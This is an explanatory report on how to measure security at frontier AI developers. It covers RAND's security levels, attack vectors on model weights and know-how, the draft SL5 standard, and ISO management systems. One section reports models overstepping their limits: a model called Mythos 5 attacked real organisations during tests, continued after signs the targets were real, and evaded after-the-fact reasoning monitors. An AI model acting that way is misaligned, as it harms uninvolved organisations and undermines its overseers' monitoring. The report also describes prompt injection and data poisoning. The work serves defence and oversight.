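# Measurable, industry-wide security for AI that keeps up with attackers

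## What AI security covers and what it means to measure it

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems, and what goes into building them, from theft and tampering. Much of it is ordinary computer security, such as controlling access, encrypting data and fixing faulty software quickly. Some of it is new, because attackers can also corrupt a model through its training data or steer it through the text it is given. The stakes are highest for frontier developers, which train the most capable models and may be attacked by nation-states.

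Measuring AI security means finding out how well safeguards work. It is fairly easy to check that a safeguard exists but hard to show that it would stop a capable attacker, and more data would only partly help.

### What needs protecting

A developer has five kinds of assets to protect: its model weights, research know-how, training data, deployed applications, and agents together with every system those agents can reach.

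Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels matched to increasingly strong attackers, and singled out weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense. RAND found that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

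Research know-how leaks more easily than model weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than someone revealing a method in conversation or a visitor seeing it on a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns the methods saves years.

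The typical harm to training data is poisoning, in which an attacker plants material from which the model learns something false or dangerous. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) found that access controls and encryption do not address this, and that developers need to filter the data. Developers often scrape their data from public sources, so they collect the poisoned material along with the rest.

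Deployed applications are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model deviate from its operator's instructions. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, mentions demonstrations in which such text extracted data from other chat sessions.

Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps by using other software, so an attack on one can damage anything it has access to. For example, an agent sold to a business could follow hidden instructions in an invoice and send a customer's files to a stranger. According to the security blog Educated Guesswork, nobody knows how to secure agents completely, and the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit what it can damage.

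### AI as target, as tool of attack and as tool of defence

AI is the target in all of these cases, but attackers and defenders also use it as a tool. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a short consultation of experts, distinguishes these three roles but notes that they interact. For example, thieves trying to steal the invented developer's weights might use someone else's model to write convincing emails to its staff, while the security team uses a third model to search its logs for signs of the thieves. That third model is also a target, and CoSAI warns that such models could leak the sensitive data they read or be fooled by falsified logs.

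The National Academies expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term, because an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to cover every entry point. AI also shortens the attacker's work, such as finding a weakness or writing a deceptive message, more readily than the defender's, much of which consists of coordinating teams and repairing live systems without breaking them. Over the longer run, the National Academies think defenders could gain more, given sustained investment. A 2026 survey of experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, had similar results. More than eight in ten thought AI very likely to improve every defensive task they were asked about, but 57% said it was helping attackers more for now. These are informed opinions, and the National Academies say that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating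 what AI can do in attack or defence.

### Security and good behaviour

Protecting a model is different from making it behave well. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates security (preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of the models) from safeguards (preventing people from putting them to dangerous use) and alignment (ensuring that the models do not cause harm on their own). A developer can succeed at security but fail at alignment, or the reverse, as when a thief steals a well-behaved model.

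With agents, the two jobs overlap. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model set to attack a fictional target gained access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

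Anthropic at first attributed this mainly to operations, but withdrew that explanation after a fuller assessment that also covered a fourth incident. Its staff had re-run one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its attack, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now cites recklessness and reasoning biased towards finishing the task.

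So both the isolation of the test environment and the model's restraint failed. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, which is plausible, but models are not always isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions. Bad behaviour can also disable a security safeguard. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions live did catch this kind of behaviour reliably. Any measure of an agent's security therefore has to include the agent's own conduct as a possible source of failure.

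### The basic terms

The examples in this table all come from the invented developer.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A single safeguard, technical or organisational, that someone can check for | A limiter holds the data leaving the weight servers to 20 gigabytes a day in all, so that copying 2 terabytes would take 100 days |
| Baseline | The minimum set of controls that every organisation in a group is expected to have | Each member of an invented trade group has a limiter, physical login keys for staff and a log of every access to weights |
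| Security management system | The recurring cycle of assigning responsibility, assessing risk, applying controls, checking them and correcting faults | Every quarter a named executive reviews the risks to the weights, has staff check the limiter and sees that they repair what they find |
| Process measure | A count of whether a control is in place | 24 of the 25 outgoing connections run through the limiter: 96% |
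| Outcome measure | A record of what happens when someone attacks | An authorised team of attackers tries 20 times to get a 2-terabyte dummy file out unnoticed and manages it 3 times: 15% |

The last two rows can easily describe the same fault. If all three successful attempts went through the one connection without a limiter, 96% coverage gave much less protection than it sounds, because attackers look for gaps rather than picking connections at random.

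Process measures are still useful. Anthropic uses filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Measuring the share of chats that passed through the filters each month would probably have exposed the gap early, but it would not have shown whether anyone had exploited it.

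### Why one company's security is not enough

Companies share suppliers, so a fault at one supplier affects all of its customers, and no customer can fix it alone. One outside partner built all four tests in which Claude models reached real systems, and Anthropic concluded that suppliers of such tests need the same monitoring and hardening as its own environments.

The losses also fall on outsiders. If thieves run the invented developer's model without its safeguards and use it against a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. A developer that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on protection, even if it calculates those losses correctly. RAND argues that one security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far beyond its own organisation, so outsiders need some shared understanding of how much security a given set of measures provides.

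Competition can also favor capability over security. Suppose the invented developer spends $30 million a year more on security than a rival, and the rival puts the money into training. Customers can compare the two models in an afternoon, but they have no way to compare the security. The National Academies see the same pattern in the early internet, when capability was easy to demonstrate and security was hard to quantify. Security came second until major incidents led to better software practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance. Consultation co-author Nadya Bliss says in the accompanying news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), that security will keep receiving less attention than capability unless incentives reward it.

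This is the case for common standards, and I would not call it proof of any particular standard.

It rests on an analogy with the 1990s and reasoning about incentives. The consultation makes no formal recommendations. A standard also does little about the rival with the smaller budget unless someone can measure whether the rival meets it.

### What a clean record means

The number of known breaches can't by itself show how secure AI companies are. Most companies would report none, which may mean that their defences are good, that no strong attacker has tried, or that one has succeeded and nobody noticed. Theft of model weights is easy to miss because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

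A small calculation shows how bad the problem is. Let the invented developer face $n$ serious attempts on its weights a year, each of which succeeds with probability $p$, and let it notice a successful theft with probability $d$. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a year without a known breach is

$$(1 - pd)^n$$

If a company faces four attempts a year to steal its model weights, its chance of a clean record depends on both $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$, the chance that the company detects a successful theft. With a good defence and good detection ($p = 0.05$, $d = 0.8$), the company has an 85% chance of detecting no thefts in a year. With a poor defence and very poor detection ($p = 0.5$, $d = 0.05$), that chance rises to 90%, even though the company loses its weights twice a year on average instead of once every five years. If nobody attacks, the chance is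 100% whatever the defence.

The Claude incidents bear this out, both at the affected organisations and at Anthropic. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the first disclosure. Neither had detected the intrusion, so either could have reported a clean record in good faith. Anthropic began looking only after another company's disclosure. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's first search then missed the fourth case, which dated from January and came to light in August. It later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That is much better evidence than an absence of reports, because Anthropic looked for incidents, but its strength depends on how well the scan could detect them.

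### Herley's argument

Better detection would not remove the difficulty altogether. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) starts from the fact that a break-in shows a system to be insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because the break-in may come tomorrow. The claim that some control is necessary for security therefore can't be refuted, since that would require identifying a secure system that lacks the control. The claim that a control is sufficient, however, can be refuted by one successful attack on a system that has it.

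Lists of controls therefore tend only to grow, because a new attack can justify adding a control but no observation can justify removing one. Herley's example is the advice to use a separate random password for every account. Each part of the advice has a reason behind it, but nobody can follow all of it, because someone with 100 accounts and passwords of modest strength would have to memorise 4,525 random bits.

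The weaker claim that a control improves security is almost as hard to test. A control makes no visible difference until someone tries the attack it is meant to stop. Attackers may be using an easier route for now, or the attack may be so rare that a comparison would need millions of users over several years. There are also too few frontier developers for a comparison of their breach rates to show whether any one control helps.

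Mathematical proof does not avoid this, because it depends on assumptions about the world. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, gives the example of the operating-system project seL4, whose researchers formally proved that information could flow only as the security policy permitted. Spectre, a processor weakness discovered five years later, broke that property.

Herley also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. That may not hold when model weights are copied, because the copying can go unnoticed. So in AI security, even proving that a system is insecure, which his asymmetry treats as possible, depends on detection.

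He does offer a partial solution, which is to state the conditions under which a control should make a visible difference. The invented developer might claim that attackers who start with one employee's laptop and password, and have two weeks, will copy no more than 280 gigabytes from the weight servers. A test can refute that claim. If the attackers fail to copy more, the test gives the claim some support for attackers of that kind, but not for one who bribes an engineer. The developer can also run the same attacks with the limiter switched off. If the results do not differ, the limiter adds nothing under those conditions, and the developer finally has a reason to drop it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly describes progress as finding counterexamples to security claims and revising the claims to account for them.

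A security claim can be tested only if it specifies the attacker's resources, time and starting access. Herley points out that no test could ever be said to have met a condition as vague as "a sufficiently motivated attacker". The claim also needs a date, because AI is changing what an attacker with given resources can do.

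## Deciding which attackers to defend against

A security target specifies an attacker and what the defenses should stop that attacker from doing. Without one, a security team can't tell whether its next $10 million should go into fences, software updates or background checks, and outsiders can't tell whether the team has spent enough. The best-known scale of targets for AI comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five classes of attacker and a level of protection against each, SL1 to SL5.

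General frameworks for computer security increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements instead of setting fixed levels. RAND accepts this for companies that mostly bear their own losses, but points out that organisations left to decide for themselves define strong security very differently. A fixed list, however, can distract a team from the particular weaknesses of its own systems. RAND leans towards fixed levels, but offers them as guidance, not as a compliance regime.

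### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time and money behind a single operation and by what the attackers have when they start. The controls in the table are examples from much longer lists, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
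| SL1 | OC1: one person with some security training, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files; fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; hardware login keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy; approval by several people for sensitive access; an insider-threat programme |
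| SL4 | OC4: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of weights even while in use; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | OC5: 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's resources | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of defence |

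OC3 covers attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher, who has almost no budget but can already reach sensitive systems, and a criminal syndicate, which has money but no access. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

The step from OC3 to OC4 matters most for a company deciding which attackers to defend against. The budget grows tenfold and, more importantly, a state can give its attackers legal cover and intercept communications for them. The budgets also understate what states can do, because they cover only a single operation. A way of breaking into a popular web browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little. According to the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations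 a year. Only a handful of operations are run at the OC5 level.

### 38 ways to steal the weights

RAND then asked how each class of attacker might get access to the weights. Through interviews with 32 experts and a literature search, it identified 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a method if there was evidence of real use, if several experts said it had been used in secret, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely.

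The vectors fall into nine categories. Four are forms of ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it (for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights). A fifth covers attacks on AI software and on the models themselves, such as querying a model enough to imitate it. The other four are hard-to-get access to data or networks, such as reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

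Some attacks need little skill or money. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when an attacker exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

For each vector and each class, the experts rated feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high). According to RAND's press release for the study (2024), an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have a more than 80% chance.

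These numbers estimate the chance that one operation completes one useful step, which may be far short of a theft. They apply to attacks on an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. They also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the cost and the risk, so a low score may mean that an attack is too expensive rather than too difficult.

Repetition changes the picture as well. If a single amateur has a 10% chance and 20 amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

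$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88$$

In practice the attempts are not independent, because all 20 amateurs face the same software. If the software has no flaw that an amateur can find, they all fail. The true figure therefore lies between 10% and 88%, and the scores alone are not enough to narrow that range.

### From attacks to levels

RAND used the scores to assign security measures to levels. If a vector scored above 1 for a class of attacker, RAND counted it as feasible for that class and put the measures against it in the lowest level meant to stop such an attacker. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs to defend against them only if it aims for SL4 or SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists of measures in further rounds with the experts, mainly to add redundancy.

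Higher security levels require different kinds of work. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied without gaps. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3 the company assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can touch the weights. At SL4 the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points and builds the most important limits into specialised hardware, which is considerably less convenient. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

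Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. If the invented developer encrypts its weights perfectly but an engineer keeps a second copy on a test server, the thief can steal that copy instead.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) specifies SL3 as 262 controls, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's general catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and a company should be able to put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months. Unlike the original scale, this list is detailed enough for a company to budget for SL3.

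### Know-how that nobody can lock in one place

The scheme depends on a company being able to gather the asset on a few servers. Research know-how can't be gathered this way, and the hypothetical developer's limiter wouldn't stop an engineer from explaining a new training method over dinner.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the earlier study's five classes of attacker and reworked the rest of its framework for what they call algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the earlier study, and six are new: surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, coaxing information out of staff, former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model collect insights for later theft.

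The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. Several attack vectors looked feasible even for the weakest attackers, including exposed passwords, faulty configurations and former employees. These vectors depend on the defender's mistakes, so hobbyists can use them as well as states.

The five insight levels rely on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal classification, monitoring of staff for unusual behaviour, and a ban on personal devices for AI research. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, security staff plant false information to trace leaks, and employees face strict rules on foreign travel. At level 5, people work on the most protected insights only in approved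 locations, on networks with no outside connection.

Restrictions that protect insights are more burdensome than those that protect weights, because they apply to conversations and daily habits. A company can therefore choose a different security level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

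Stolen weights and stolen training methods also differ in how much they help a thief. Weights can be used immediately, while a training method helps only someone with enough computing power, data and skilled staff to use it. But the method can improve every model they build afterwards, so it may be worth more than any one set of weights to an attacker that wants to build its own frontier models. In their summary of the study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to choose which insights to protect.

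### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026) is a preliminary draft, but it is the most detailed attempt to describe the top of the scale. It uses RAND's OC5 as its attacker, which means about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't mean they endorse the text.

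The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. It reprints selected controls from the catalogue and adds what SL5 requires, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what is new. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

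The central idea is an isolated network with even more isolated enclaves inside it. The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It can join several sites, but each link between them needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. All work directly on the weights, including training and running the model, happens in weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Nobody can write code interactively in an enclave, so researchers, and models that run their own experiments, do that elsewhere on the network.

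A hardware device then limits how much data can leave an enclave, which should make stealing the weights infeasibly slow even if nobody notices the thief. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Where they aren't, Thiergart and colleagues say that developers need other controls. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

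Under the limit, larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media, so a company might no longer be able to train one model across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could synchronise the sites once a day. Experts disagreed about output limits well before this draft. In RAND's interviews, some called them incredibly useful with almost no side effects, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

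Thiergart and colleagues are open about what they haven't resolved:

- whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help
- whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned or manipulative data before it enters the network
- whether long-distance links can withstand a state, even with several encryption devices
- whether chips with the required protections will be available in time
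- whether it means much for a company's own security officer to certify its buildings, where a government would otherwise do it

The draft is also missing numbers. The bandwidth limit is still an open question, and the original NIST control on data theft requires organisations to run exfiltration tests at a frequency they choose, but the draft leaves that frequency blank. Two developers could therefore follow the text equally faithfully while one let out a hundred times as much data a day as the other. That is forgivable in a first draft, but nobody can yet use the draft to check a claim of SL5. The draft also lacks measures specific to a model that tries to copy itself out, although Thiergart and colleagues count this as a kind of insider threat.

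The main intended user is a developer close to fully automating AI research, a point that OpenAI expects to reach by 2028. But the project's own web page, SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, acknowledges that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after such automation. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, one of RAND's original authors, proposes a national effort to close the gap. No version 0.2 seems to have followed. An unofficial copy of the text from the SL5 Task Force (2026) lists its last update as 4 June 2026 and is still numbered 0.1.

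### What the companies promise

Frontier developers publish frameworks that set how much protection a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things. RAND noted in 2024 that these frameworks often defined security levels by the attackers each level should stop, but didn't yet include concrete plans for security measures.

The 2025 editions of three developers' frameworks set security requirements in different ways. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that substantially sped up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, before the company rewrote it in 2026, used its own levels. Its ASL-3 security standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training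 to make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covered criminal groups and most insiders but expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed security controls for "High" capability. OpenAI had no finished standard for "Critical" capability and promised to halt development until it had one.

These promises differ in how far an outsider could check them. Someone could compare Google DeepMind's tiers directly with RAND's lists, but only if they could see which controls are in place. Anthropic's old wording named the attackers, so a test could in principle have refuted it. An auditor could check that every item on OpenAI's list was present, but would still not know which attackers those items would stop. In all three cases, the company itself judged whether a model had reached the threshold.

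Outsiders know little about companies' actual security levels. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the claim came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3".

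Anthropic's admission about its own security may be better evidence. According to Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the required level. The admission deserves more weight than the claim about the industry because a company has little reason to invent a weakness of its own.

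### SL3 or SL4 for the invented developer

Suppose the invented developer has finished SL2 and has to choose which security level to aim for next. Its current model writes invoices and answers customers, and a successor now in training may be able to do much of the work of an AI researcher. Criminals would want either model, while a state would mainly want the successor.

The choice turns on four quantities, and the developer can only guess at them. Let $a$ be the chance that an OC4 group tries to steal the successor in a given year, $s_3$ and $s_4$ the group's chances of success against SL3 and SL4, and $C$ the extra yearly cost of SL4, including slower research. SL4 is worth having if the loss from a theft exceeds

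$$L^* = \frac{C}{a\,(s_3 - s_4)}$$

With $a = 0.3$, $s_3 = 0.6$, $s_4 = 0.2$ and $C$ = $60 million, the threshold is $500 million. If SL4 only lowers the success rate to 0.4, the threshold doubles to $1 billion. If $s_4$ is still 0.2 but the probability of an attempt is only 0.1, the threshold is $1.5 billion.

Suppose the company would lose $300 million in sales, and the total harm to everyone, including the company, would be $2 billion. Under all three sets of assumptions, SL3 is the better choice if the company counts only its own losses, and SL4 is better if it counts everyone's. The choice here depends more on whose losses count than on the uncertain estimates.

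The formula is much more sensitive to $s_3 - s_4$ when that difference is small. RAND's experts disagreed most at this end of the scale. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every attacker, in which case SL4 would add no protection. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and anyone who believes the same of OC4 should also oppose paying for SL4. The case for SL4 therefore depends on SL3 being insufficient and SL4 being able to seriously hinder an OC4 operation.

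The developer can have RAND's 262 controls for SL3 in place within a year, but the specialised hardware for SL4 takes longer to order and install. RAND generally advises companies to get one level working properly before investing in the next, but to start early on slow items if they will need several levels within a few years. A sensible plan is to protect both models at SL3 now, order the SL4 hardware at the same time, and bring the successor to SL4 before anyone uses it for research. If the hardware comes late, the developer will have to either wait or use the successor with less protection than planned, and it should decide which before the deadline.

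SL4 need not ruin the company's business. At about four bytes of text per token, the existing limit of 20 gigabytes a day allows roughly five billion tokens of output. If the company's agents produce one billion tokens a day, enforcing the limit in hardware would not reduce its sales. The same limit might reduce sales for a company that generates video.

The developer should also state its target as a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Instead of "We aim for SL4", it could write that, from January 2028, fewer than one in five operations that each have 100 specialists, state support, a year and $10 million will obtain a copy of the successor's weights.

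### Judgement and measurement

All of this is based on expert opinion. Nobody has counted how often OC4 groups attack companies with SL3 protection and how often they succeed. RAND describes its scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of what the experts told it, since some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies, which know their systems best but would also pay for the controls. For the insight levels, 20 experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined and converted to a five-point scale, so the result looks more precise than the experts' answers were.

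The scores for weights also describe only attacks on a company with SL1 protection. RAND published no matching scores for the same attacks on a company that has put the SL4 controls in place, and those are the scores a buyer most wants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues went further by comparing the attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the countermeasures and adjusting the levels where the two didn't match, but both sides of that comparison are still judgements.

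RAND did reject any claim that a type of attacker couldn't do something if records showed such attackers doing it. It couldn't use records to rule out claims that an attack was possible, because most advanced operations stay secret. Judging states only by their known attacks would make them look weaker than they are. Relying on experts who have seen classified cases is therefore reasonable, although outsiders have to trust them.

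A stronger defence is that each level is a testable claim of the kind Herley asked for. To test SL3, a company can hire ten experienced professionals, give them $1 million and several months, and see whether they can steal the weights. It doesn't matter much that the levels began as opinion, as long as someone then tries to refute them.

The defence works well for SL2 and SL3 but gets steadily weaker at higher levels. A large company could afford a full trial of SL4, which would take 100 specialists and up to $10 million, but no contractor can legally intercept a country's telephone traffic or blackmail an engineer. A full trial of SL5 would cost up to $1 billion and take years. Companies can test only parts of these levels, such as whether the hardware limit holds when an attacker controls every computer behind it. The experts also agreed least about the levels that are hardest to test.

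The word "level" is also ambiguous. RAND defines SL3 as stopping OC3 attackers, and separately lists controls that experts expected to achieve this. When a newspaper reports that a company is "just below SL3", it probably means that the company lacks some of the controls. But the listed controls stay the same while attackers improve, so a company could have every control on the 2024 list and no longer stop OC3 attackers. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen less-resourced attackers in particular, and ten professionals with a good model may soon do what used to take 50. Anyone who claims a level should therefore say which edition of the controls they used and when someone last attacked them.

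## Choosing controls and managing them

A company aiming for SL3 can start from RAND's list of 262 controls, but its staff also have to keep repairing limiters that fail and finding new servers that went online without one. A company uses a security management system to make sure this work gets done. Published frameworks include standards for running such a system and catalogues of controls to choose from while running it, and a company usually needs one of each.

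### The management cycle

ISO/IEC 27001, the leading international standard for managing information security, describes the cycle in some detail. Every step produces a record that auditors later rely on heavily.

The company first writes a scope statement, which defines what the system covers, and an inventory of the assets inside it. The invented developer's inventory has to list every copy of its weights, including forgotten ones on test servers, along with its training data, its 25 outgoing connections, and each agent with the tools it can use. Outsiders should read the scope statement first, because a company can leave its research cluster out of scope and still earn a certificate. That certificate would be accurate but nearly useless to anyone worried about stolen weights. The boundary is even less clear when a company rents computers. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239,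 treats security in a shared facility as the joint responsibility of the operator, the tenants and the owners of the models, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026). A developer that rents servers should therefore record which controls it expects the operator to run.

Next, the company names an owner for each risk. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the owner must approve the plan for treating the risk and accept whatever risk remains. The signed acceptance is the record. At the invented developer, the head of product owns the risk that an agent sends a customer's files to a stranger. This is slightly awkward, because the same person loses sales if the agent becomes less useful, but it makes one person responsible for weighing security against usefulness.

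The owner then estimates how often each kind of harm might happen and how bad it would be, and records the estimates in a risk register, a table with one row per risk. Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), a draft revision of NIST guidance, explains how to use these registers to build a risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders see technology risks alongside the company's other risks.

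Suppose the developer's agents meet $n = 4$ invoices with hidden instructions a year, each works with probability $p = 0.25$, and a leak costs $L$ = 400,000 dollars. The expected yearly loss in dollars is

$$npL = 4 \times 0.25 \times 400{,}000 = 400{,}000$$

A filter that stops the agent from emailing addresses the customer hasn't approved might prevent three-quarters of these leaks, which would save $300,000 a year at a cost of, say, $100,000. These inputs are all guesses, but the filter still pays for itself unless the true expected loss is less than a third of the estimate. The guesses are in the register, so someone can later compare them with what happened.

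When a company chooses its controls, it produces perhaps the most useful record in the cycle, which ISO/IEC 27001 calls the Statement of Applicability. The statement lists the controls the company needs, why it needs them, and whether each is in place. The company must also compare its choices with the 93 controls in the standard's annex and justify every one it leaves out. A company that writes all its own software can reasonably exclude the control on outsourced development. Cost is a weaker reason for excluding a control unless the register shows that the risk is small. Companies can add controls from elsewhere, so the invented developer would include RAND's SL3 list in its statement.

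A company can also use the same document to regularly consider which controls to drop. If a test shows that a control adds nothing, the company can record the result there as its reason for removing it.

Operation is the daily work of running the controls. It leaves logs, repair tickets and approvals, which are harder to produce after the fact than a policy is. (NIST has a separate guide to turning such records into measures.)

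At planned intervals, an internal auditor, who must not audit their own work, checks whether staff do what the documents require and writes up the findings. At the invented developer, the auditor discovers that one of the 25 outgoing connections bypasses the limiter. Senior managers then review the findings, recent incidents and changes in the risks, and record their decisions and the funding they approved in the minutes. Executives don't always have the background for this review. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026) reports that NIST drafted a new edition of its security handbook for them in October 2026, the first revision since 2006.

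To correct the fault, staff have to close the gap, find out why the connection bypassed the limiter, look for the same fault elsewhere, and confirm later that the repair works. If an engineer opened the connection for a supplier during a rushed migration, the lasting repair is a rule that no connection goes live until the limiter covers it. Staff record the fault, its cause, the action taken and the result, and the next round of the cycle starts from that record.

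ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company decide how often to reassess its risks but requires a new assessment when something significant changes. An AI company should define "significant" carefully, because an engineer can give an agent a new tool in an hour, and that tool can change the risk more than a year of ordinary changes to the office network.

### What the management standards add

An outside body can certify a company against ISO/IEC 27001, with a full audit every three years and smaller ones at least yearly in between. The certificate shows that the company runs the cycle within the stated scope, but not which attackers the controls would stop. The standard doesn't specify any attackers, so one certified company may have assessed its risks with a lone amateur in mind and another with a foreign intelligence service in mind.

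ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same cycle to AI. The two standards share a structure, so a company can run both with one set of audits and reviews. The main addition is an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. This assessment is relevant to the invented developer, whose choice between SL3 and SL4 depended on whether it counted only its own losses. A risk register can easily leave out losses to others. The developer can record them in the impact assessment, but the standard does not require it to base its spending on them.

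The annex of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and origin, documentation over a system's life, and information for users. Few of them would slow down a thief, so a developer also needs the security standard.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001. A company can hold that certificate and still have the weaknesses Anthropic admitted in its August risk report. A customer worried about theft by states learns far more from that admission than from the certificate.

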